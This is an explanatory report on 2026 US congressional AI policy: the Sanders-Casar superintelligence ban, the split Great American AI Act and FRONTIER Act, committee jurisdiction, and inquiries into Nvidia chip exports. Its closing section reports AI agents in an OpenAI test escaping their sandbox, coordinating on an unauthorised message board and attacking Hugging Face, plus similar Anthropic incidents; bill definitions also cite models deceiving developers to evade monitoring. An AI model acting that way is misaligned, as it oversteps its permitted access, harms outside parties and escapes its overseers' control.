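Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas published the text of a much stricter bill on September 23, 2026. They had announced it as "forthcoming" on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains and AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to the sponsors' statement in *Sanders, Casar Introduce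 Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (Orlando Advocate).

For other advanced AI, the bill would pause development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that companies would then submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its final approval before releasing it to the public. These requirements would amount to a full licensing system for frontier models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

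The bill's second prohibition has caused the most difficulty. It covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, points out that any one of six such traits is enough to make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. The first trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors' own statement said that existing models could already automate research to build smarter AI.

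Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw models that leading companies have already built. That follows from the bill's wording and the sponsors' description of current models. Some supporters may want this, but Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and praised the technology's potential for medicine. If he wants to keep existing models in use for such purposes, the definition needs to be revised. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

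Several people who work at AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Daniel Castro, president of a technology policy think tank, said in ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) that a ban would hold back medicine, research and productivity. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

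News reports on the Senate version, S. 5493, do not name the committee that received it. Commerce is a likely destination, since it received Sanders's earlier bill to halt construction of new data centres, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs would have a stronger claim to the new bill than it had to Romney's, because the new bill would create a cabinet department. A House version could involve at least four committees: Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, Oversight because of the new department, and Foreign Affairs because of the instruction to seek international agreements.

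In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. Fewer House committees would also have jurisdiction over a bill without a new department or the foreign policy provisions, though its sponsors would still have to define the research they wanted to stop. According to Reason, the full bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

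### Klobuchar's planned bill and Cruz's interest

By September 2026 Cruz was willing to discuss at least one new duty for AI developers. Klobuchar was preparing a bill on nuclear and biological threats made possible by AI, and both senators said they hoped to make progress on it, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Cruz told a television audience, "This is scary stuff." Klobuchar said the bill would require developers to work with government experts to test their models.

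The report did not say which models the bill would cover, which agency would test them, or whether a bad result could stop a release. Cruz's support could depend on these details. If the bill required developers to cooperate with testers, it would resemble the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and if it also allowed the government to prohibit a release, it would be close to Romney's. Like Romney's, the bill focuses on a few catastrophic threats, which Republicans may find easier to accept than a bill that also covers civil liberties and labour markets.

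Cruz's other comments that month were less encouraging for supporters of regulation. Jacob Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher, had alarmed many lawmakers with a public warning. Cruz shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that also gave to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

President Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June he signed an order creating a process for developers to voluntarily share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September he and six technology chief executives signed an accord that relied mainly on voluntary measures, including safety assessments by internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord left room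 for later regulation. For now, senators who dislike mandates can cite both arrangements to argue that the government is already acting.

Klobuchar's bill would still start from a better position than the earlier ones. She sits on the Commerce Committee, which would likely receive the bill, and its chair, Cruz, has spoken well of the idea. The bill should keep that advantage if Cantwell, who wants enforceable standards, replaces him in January. In its December report, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain.

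### Why licences, thresholds and audits face different objections

Opponents of licensing object mainly to the government's power to refuse permission. A review can delay a useful product, and a large company can withstand the delay more easily than a new one. The R Street Institute argues that developers should not have to prove their innocence of hypothetical harms. Romney and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem in their bill, where they urged that new requirements not keep new companies out. The bill's high compute threshold would have helped by exempting companies that trained smaller models.

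A compute threshold may also cover the wrong models. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, criticise earlier American and European rules for using arbitrary thresholds based on computing power instead of actual risk. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model that took less computation to train, and it covers a growing number of harmless ones as training runs get larger.

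The two Senate bills would have made the threshold hard to update. Under Romney's bill, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend any changes to Congress at least every two years. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. These provisions would keep an agency from extending its own reach, but they could also leave the threshold at 10^26 for years after everyone involved agreed it was wrong.

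Rules based on a model's abilities, like the Sanders-Casar ban, target the risk more directly but are harder to follow, because a company may not know whether a model can deceive people until the model has been built and tested. Romney's bill was meant to combine the advantages of compute-based and ability-based rules. It used compute to decide which models needed an evaluation, and the evaluation to decide which ones the office could block.

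Beier and MacCarthy oppose compute thresholds but would still have the government license every frontier model. It would base each licence on an audit by an approved independent firm, using standards from a neutral agency such as NIST. An audit would count as approved after a set time unless the government objected, as in American merger reviews. This would limit delays but would not satisfy anyone who objects to needing permission at all.

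Audit requirements that don't involve a licence have more support from industry. Illinois requires annual independent audits for large models, and Beier and MacCarthy note that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the law. An audit can still be intrusive, and someone has to decide who is qualified to carry it out, but a company can usually keep selling its model during a dispute with the auditor. Preemption is a bigger problem for audit and disclosure bills, because several states have already passed such laws and members of Congress disagree about whether a federal law should replace them.

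Beier and MacCarthy also argue that the executive branch already runs a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system" through export controls. They say the administration used these powers as a "kill switch" in an episode involving Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. They want Congress to make export control decisions follow the same standards as domestic AI law. A bill to do this would change rules that BIS administers, which would give House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking grounds to claim jurisdiction over it.

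### What the outcomes have in common

| Proposal | What triggers the duty | Regulator | Committee | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Developing sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | New independent body | None | Discussed at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing |
| Thune-Klobuchar bill, S. 3312 (2023) | Using AI for certain important decisions or functions | Commerce Department | Senate Commerce | Reported in December 2024; lapsed |
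| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178 (2024) | None for its voluntary standards | NIST | Senate Commerce | Reported in December 2024; lapsed |
| Romney bill, S. 5616 (2024) | More than 10^26 operations, plus tests of purpose and access | New Commerce Department office | Senate Commerce | Referred; lapsed |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Senate Commerce | Referred |
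| Sanders-Casar bill, S. 5493 (2026) | Superintelligence, precursor traits or advanced AI development | New Department of AI | Not confirmed | Introduced |
| Klobuchar proposal (2026) | Not yet public | Not yet public | None | In preparation in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Part of the divided Great American AI Act | See next section | See next section | See next section |

Whether a bill's sponsors sat on the Commerce Committee is a fairly good guide to whether the committee approved it. All eight sponsors of the Thune-Klobuchar bill were members, as were Cantwell and Young. Moran and Blackburn were the only members who sponsored either of the two bills with a 10^26 threshold. Martin Heinrich, the lead sponsor of the CREATE AI Act, was not on the committee, but Young was a cosponsor and the committee approved the bill.

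A sponsor's seat on the Commerce Committee may matter less than it appears to. Members know what their chair and colleagues will accept, and they may write milder bills for that reason. The bills that advanced were milder and had better-connected sponsors, and there are too few of them to tell which of these explains why they advanced.

Opposition from the chair can explain why at most one of the two referred threshold bills stalled. Cantwell had no realistic chance to act on Romney's bill before the Congress ended. Cruz had more than a year to act on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but his own proposals took the opposite approach. His interest in Klobuchar's idea suggests he might accept some compulsory testing, so he may have objected to the breadth of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, or changed his mind as the warnings grew stronger.

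None of these Senate bills is known to have failed because several committees had to act on it. That can happen much more easily in the House, which referred a bill to suspend certain state AI laws to twelve committees. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* lists that referral as the last action. The number of committees may not be why the bill stalled, since preempting state laws is divisive enough to stop a bill in one committee.

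The division of AI among Senate committees had a less direct effect. Judiciary's subcommittee heard the case for licensing, and a Homeland Security subcommittee heard the evidence on weapons and cyberattacks. Most of the senators who wrote the bills sat on those subcommittees. The bills then went to Commerce, so the members who had done the most work on them could not schedule a markup or vote in one.

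## Why was the Great American AI Act split up, and did that help?

In 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to put much of domestic AI policy into one bill, the Great American AI Act. As many as eight House committees could have claimed part of it, so its contents moved forward as about a dozen separate bills. The Science Committee approved the less controversial ones within weeks. The safety rules for frontier models went to Energy and Commerce, and there is no sign that the committee had held a hearing on them by December 4. Splitting the bill reduced the number of committees involved, but members still disagreed about whether federal rules should replace state laws.

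### What the June draft combined

Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft on June 4 to collect comments before formally introducing it. Its four titles covered frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft also included protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, tougher penalties for AI-assisted fraud, and education programmes from school lessons to university scholarships.

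Saxena reports that there were eight committees but does not list them. The draft was never introduced, so the Speaker never referred it to committees, but House rules suggest most of the eight. Energy and Commerce could have claimed the duties on AI companies, Science the research and testing, and Education and Workforce the whistleblower protections. Judiciary could have claimed the fraud penalties, Homeland Security the cybersecurity provisions, and Foreign Affairs international cooperation. In the Senate, the whole draft would probably have gone to the Commerce Committee, so it needed to be split only for the House.

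The draft offered AI companies and their critics a trade. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check them every six months. In return, states could not have regulated how AI models were built, only how people used them. Both the audits and the limits on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

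The trade had critics in both parties. The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft within hours, and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed its limits on state laws. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to Energy and Commerce and its chair, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

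Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, but IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that neither has a leadership role there. They could argue for the bill inside the committee that mattered most but could not schedule a hearing or markup.

### How many bills went to the Science Committee

Saxena's article describes the eleven bills in two different ways. It opens by saying that eleven bills cleared the Science Committee in July and that the frontier safety bill was separate. It later says that the draft's authors split the whole draft into eleven bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject.

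Committee records support the first account, except for the date. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026) lists by number the ten AI bills that the committee approved on June 25. The eleventh was probably the USA Act, on international technical standards for AI and other new technologies. It was the only bill focused on AI on the July 21 agenda, *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 3168, H.R. 8437, and H.R. 9326* (House Science Committee, 2026). Including the frontier safety bill, there were at least twelve bills.

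Some of these bills were older than the draft. The House numbers bills in the order members introduce them, and four of the ten have lower numbers than the AI OVERWATCH Act of December 2025. Senate Commerce approved a version of one of the four, the CREATE AI Act, in 2024. The draft had combined existing proposals with new ones, so splitting it partly meant letting the existing ones continue as separate bills.

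| Part of the June draft | Bill that carried it | Committee | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent legal basis for CAISI | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Science | Approved 29 to 0 on June 25 |
| Shared computing for researchers | CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) | Science | Approved 29 to 0 on June 25 |
| AI education | LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584) and NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 5351) | Science | Approved on June 25 |
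| International standards | USA Act (H.R. 9326) | Science | On the July 21 agenda; probably approved |
| Frontier safety rules and limits on state laws | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Energy and Commerce, then Science | Referred on July 23 |
| Whistleblower protections and fraud penalties | None of the twelve bills | None | Left out |

Leaving out the whistleblower protections also removed the Education and Workforce Committee's clearest claim to jurisdiction over the frontier safety bill. The bill would let members of the public report safety incidents to the government confidentially. Employees could presumably use this channel too, but nothing in the bill would stop their employers from retaliating.

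### Why the Science Committee could move so quickly

Most of the Science bills would fund research and training or have NIST write voluntary guidelines. They would put few obligations on companies and would not limit state laws. Two of the ten bills received one opposing vote each, and the rest received none, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

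Democrats who disliked the June draft could support these parts of it. Valerie Foushee, a leader of the commission that had rejected the draft, won amendments on independent AI testing and on deceptive music and images, according to the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026). Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat and also a commission member, praised the ten bills in *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026).

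The committee also moved quickly by putting off disagreements. The June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years. The bill before the committee authorised $20 million a year, still twice the maximum Congress had provided for 2026. Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million a year, as in the draft, then withdrew the amendment. Brian Babin, the committee's chair, agreed that the office needed more money but wanted to settle the figure later.

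Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted NIST to study how data centres' energy and water use affected nearby communities. She said the majority threatened to withdraw the data centre bill if she offered her amendment, so she did not offer it. Babin replied that he encouraged debate but that members should not assume their ideas would be considered. Members therefore agreed less about what the bills should contain than the near-unanimous votes suggest.

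### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with Trahan and two other members from each party. Like two earlier Senate bills, it covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used to refine a model after its original training.

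The bill places more duties on larger developers. The figures come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the revenue and spending tests cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Which companies qualify | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun training, a model above the threshold | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
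| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a risk plan; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also have a licensed verifier judge whether its safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

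A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending tests to move up a tier. A start-up with almost no revenue would therefore stay in the lowest tier and would not have to write a risk plan, even if it spent billions of dollars on a dangerous model.

The risk plans cover catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

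Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

The annual auditor would check whether a company had followed its own plan, but a company could follow a weak plan. The licensed verifier would therefore also judge whether the plan and other safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines "acceptable" as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risks. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, because they would have to compare ordinary commercial benefits with a small chance of disaster.

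The government would license the verifiers rather than the models. A large developer would have to file its ownership and contact details and pay a fee before developing or releasing a frontier model, but the department would have no general power to refuse permission.

The Secretary of Commerce could, however, suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days after making a preliminary decision that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order, based on fuller written findings, would last 90 days and could be renewed. Deliberately violating an order could lead to ten years in prison.

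These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This partly answers Beier and MacCarthy's complaint that the government already uses export controls as an improvised licensing system. Read literally, the provision could also stop BIS from using export controls for that purpose.

The department could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it. Under the two Senate bills, the department would have had to wait for Congress before raising it.

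### How the preemption clause changed

The FRONTIER Act still offered limits on state laws in exchange for safety duties, but it narrowed those limits. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in just three areas, all tied to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The June draft would have blocked a much wider range of laws on how companies build AI. Trahan's office said the draft would have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave that law alone unless the disclosures concerned catastrophic risk.

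The new clause was narrower but had no expiry date, so states would no longer get their powers back after three years. The bill would still let states enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate the use of AI, including their own agencies' use of it.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan both presented the bill as a single national standard. On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep only stronger laws. For example, the federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would replace a state deadline of 15 days, but not one of 48 hours.

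Some comparisons would be harder. If a state required more frequent audits but gave auditors less access to company records, someone would have to decide whether its law was stronger overall. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. His hesitation is easy to understand. Under a federal minimum, states could still set stricter rules of their own, so companies would get much less in return for accepting the new duties.

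### Which committees received the FRONTIER Act

The House sent the bill to two committees, Energy and Commerce as the primary committee and Science as an additional one, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eight committees could have claimed jurisdiction over the June draft.

The bill's wording may have helped. Its title refers to AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", almost the same phrase House rules use for the broadest subject in the Energy and Commerce Committee's jurisdiction. Similar words recur in the definitions, even in the one for a company's spending on AI. This only suggests that the drafters had the committee in mind, because drafters also use such language to show that a bill falls within Congress's constitutional power over commerce.

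Judiciary was not on the list, even though the bill includes prison terms and sets special rules for challenging emergency orders in court. A criminal penalty evidently does not always bring in that committee. The Parliamentarian may have regarded the penalty as a minor part of a bill that mainly regulates companies, or Judiciary may not have pressed its claim to jurisdiction.

### Why Energy and Commerce did not act

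In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act when the House returned in November. He also said the pieces of the original package could be combined into one bill, ready for a floor vote in December. None of the Science bills had reached the House floor by then, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

The hearing does not seem to have happened. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 account of the bill covers its introduction and Trahan's revision but mentions no hearing. There is also no sign of a combined bill. House leaders could in principle combine the bills for a floor vote, but that would tie research and education programmes with almost unanimous support to the dispute over state laws. Any bill that has not become law will lapse on January 3.

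Jurisdiction gave Guthrie, as chair of Energy and Commerce, the primary committee, control over when the bill would move. Obernolte could take the less controversial parts to Babin, who was willing to schedule them, but had no similar alternative for rules on AI companies. The number of committees is a poor explanation for the delay, because Energy and Commerce did not need permission from Science to hold a hearing, and Science had already shown it could approve AI bills quickly.

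The calendar explains more, because the House had its August recess soon after the bill's introduction and another break before the November elections. In mid-September, Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a scheduled recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Guthrie's committee was also busy trying to speed up permits for energy projects and other construction. It had held 18 hearings on the subject over the two-year Congress, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Rules Committee Hearing*.

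Still, the committee held 18 hearings on permits, so it probably could have held one on frontier AI if its chair had wanted to. In July it had approved 17 bills at one markup, including one to protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. That bill passed 52 to 0, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The House Committee on Energy and Commerce Advances 17 Bills*. Members may not have introduced the FRONTIER Act by then, so the committee did not necessarily pass over it. But the vote shows that the committee could act on a problem related to AI when its members agreed.

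Disagreement over the bill's terms therefore seems the best explanation for why it got no hearing, with the short calendar making it easier to wait. The evidence is circumstantial, because it does not include Guthrie's own reasons. Scalise's comments in June suggest that Republican leaders wanted a different bill from Guthrie. Democrats also had a reason to wait, because their AI commission planned to give Hakeem Jeffries a proposal by the end of the year to use if they won the House. After the election, Trahan could expect better terms in January than a Republican committee would offer in December.

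### What splitting gained and lost

Splitting the draft meant that the research, testing and education bills could advance regardless of the dispute over state laws. This helped less than one might assume from the number of approvals, because some of the bills already existed, their sponsors had postponed arguments about money, and a committee vote does not guarantee time on the House floor.

The split also reduced the sponsors' bargaining power. Members who wanted more research funding could now vote for it without accepting limits on state laws, so members who wanted those limits could no longer offer the research bills in exchange. The central trade, safety duties for preemption, survived the split because the FRONTIER Act still contained both. Trahan's November revision put that trade in doubt by letting stronger state laws stand.

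Splitting the draft was probably the better choice for the approved bills, which might otherwise have stalled in the same dispute as the frontier rules. For the frontier rules, the split reduced the number of committees from as many as eight to two, but left the rules under a chair who had shown no public sign of wanting to advance them.

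## Who investigates when AI or chip controls fail?

No committee has sole responsibility for investigating failures in chip controls or AI safety, and several can investigate the same event. In November and December 2026, House and Senate committees published licensing records and questioned Nvidia's leaders about how American chips had reached China. Congress obtained much less information from OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems in July. A Senate subcommittee on disaster management opened an inquiry, but OpenAI's chief executive declined to testify.

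Most inquiries start with a letter asking for documents or a meeting. The recipient can refuse unless the committee issues a subpoena, a binding order to testify or hand over records. House Rule XI and Senate Rule XXVI let standing committees and their subcommittees issue subpoenas. The majority party usually controls this power, so members of the minority can write to a company but can't make it answer.

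### What the licensing records showed

The Nvidia inquiry centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and both companies deny wrongdoing. Congress took much more interest after October 29, 2026, when the Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset.

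House Foreign Affairs could get some of the evidence without Nvidia's help. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the committee publish confidential licence information if withholding it would be contrary to the national interest, as Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) explains. Brian Mast, the committee's chair, used this authority on November 19. The records showed that companies had asked to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved nearly 880,000 of them, about a quarter, across 21 applications.

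Four of the buyers were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals for 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. Together these are nearly a third of the total. Mast also said that two companies named in Nvidia's applications were fronts for smuggling.

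None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS at the Commerce Department, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped the shipments. The records are much better evidence about the administration's licensing policy than about smuggling, since smugglers avoid applying for licences.

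Members had wanted this information for almost a year. On December 16, 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, asked Commerce for a briefing on the decision to allow H200 sales. Six days later Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, asked the department to disclose the applications and approvals, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. By July 2026 Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of applications and their status, Kessler told Shepardson and Freifeld, so some members may have known much of this months before the public did.

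Foreign Affairs had published licence data before. In October 2021 the committee voted to release records that Commerce had given it that May on two Chinese companies, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to Malay Mail's *Huawei, SMIC received billions worth of US tech over six months* (2021). BIS objected that "an arbitrary snapshot in time" could politicise licensing and misrepresent its decisions, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. The 2026 records stop in May, so the same caution applies to them.

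### The closed House interviews

The chairs of Foreign Affairs, the China select committee and House Intelligence wrote jointly to Huang and to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on November 12. They gave both men until the following evening to agree to private, transcribed interviews, and warned that Foreign Affairs would otherwise issue a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026).

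Huang answered questions for nearly 12 hours on December 1. Only four members questioned him: Mast and Meeks from Foreign Affairs, and Moolenaar and Ro Khanna from the China committee. According to their summary of the transcript, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times (Los Angeles Times, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026). These counts are weak evidence about whether Huang was hiding anything, since they depend partly on what the members asked.

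CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* compares Huang's later answers with his May 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Meeks said after the interview that Huang now accepted that some American chips had been diverted to China, though not specifically Nvidia's. Huang also said he had regularly deleted messages, including some with President Trump, and promised to keep them in future. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that the committees obtained a memo the White House had given him about his testimony.

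Teter testified the next day. Lawmakers said he contradicted Huang and left them doubting how carefully Nvidia had followed the law. Mast compared Nvidia's controls to those of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Questioning the two men separately let the committees compare their accounts.

WXXI News reported that Huang was under oath, but Hakeem Jeffries had said the day before that Huang apparently would not be. The discrepancy matters less because knowingly lying to a congressional investigation is a crime even without an oath.

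### Why House Intelligence was not in the room

Rick Crawford, the Intelligence Committee's chair, signed the November letter to Huang but withdrew his committee from the interviews on November 30. His spokesperson said Foreign Affairs would lead the unclassified questioning to make the best use of limited time, while Intelligence pursued matters that needed a classified setting. The Daily Beast's *Republicans Accused of Plot to Bury Sex-Mad CEO Spy Scandal* quotes his office calling this "divide and conquer" oversight. Crawford also worried that members might reveal classified information in their questions.

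Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that its regular intelligence briefings made its members "uniquely positioned" to ask how chips had evaded export controls. He thought leaving them out could delay the truth. Some Republicans on the committee were unhappy too. Drozdiak and Birnbaum report in *Nvidia CEO Huang to avoid intelligence panel scrutiny in Congress hearing* that Ann Wagner called the committee's absence "disgraceful", though she expected a classified hearing with all its members instead.

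Crawford's concern about secrets was reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain a withdrawal the day before the interview, since he had known for weeks that it would be unclassified. Himes may have overstated how much his committee could add. He had just told CNN that the eight congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive briefings did not know whether the FBI had opened a counterintelligence investigation into the former Megaspeed executive.

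Crawford's office said it had already requested classified information. A Democratic spokesperson said Crawford had not formally requested a classified interview with either man, according to International Business Times' *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026). Both statements could be true, because his office could have requested information without formally requesting an interview.

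### The public Senate hearing

Senate Banking questioned Huang in public on December 3. The committee had also sought testimony from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but he had dropped off the witness list, leaving Huang as the only witness. Each member had little time, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said he had five minutes and "could use five hours", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies at public Senate hearing*.

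Huang's opening statement on Thursday was much like the one he had given the House on Tuesday, but he was more definite about smuggling. He had told House members he had "seen reports", and he now acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China, while describing the supply chain as complicated. He still denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold chips for diversion.

| Forum | Power to compel | What it heard | What it had published by December 4 |
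|---|---|---|---|
| House Foreign Affairs | Threatened subpoenas; held licence records | Huang and Teter in private | Licence records; Huang transcript |
| House China select committee | Left the subpoena threat to Foreign Affairs | The same interviews | Huang transcript, jointly |
| House Intelligence | Requested classified information | Took no part in the interviews | No known findings |
| Senate Banking | Subpoena power under Senate rules | Huang in public | The hearing itself |

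When the House transcript came out on December 4, Mast and Moolenaar again called for export control legislation, which had gained support during the inquiry.

### The inquiries into OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that develops open AI models and tools. About 10,000 agents took part in the test. Chris Painter of the nonprofit METR later told senators that roughly 1,200 of them had joined an unauthorised message board, and that some 700 of those had helped attack Hugging Face.

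The first organised demand for information came from members who could not compel an answer. On August 10, Greg Casar led a group of members who sent OpenAI 23 questions, with answers due two weeks later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). He and 18 others also asked Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange hearings with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed similar incidents in late July.

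OpenAI replied a week late. Both companies supplied some information but not the logs Casar wanted, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Anthropic also did not say how often the models it uses internally had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. Casar set a new deadline of September 15, which he again had no way to enforce.

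Josh Hawley was in a stronger position because he chaired a subcommittee of Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, whose full name includes disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. On September 9 he sent OpenAI 16 questions and a broad request for documents, due on October 1 (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). The parent committee's work on cybersecurity gave him a plausible connection to the subject, but he probably chose the subcommittee more because he chaired it.

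Democratic senators Richard Blumenthal and Chris Van Hollen also contacted OpenAI. Blumenthal asked about reports that its agents had used public websites to coordinate, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to get immediate access to information about the models' risks. OpenAI responded publicly to Hawley and Van Hollen by pointing to the report it had already published, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

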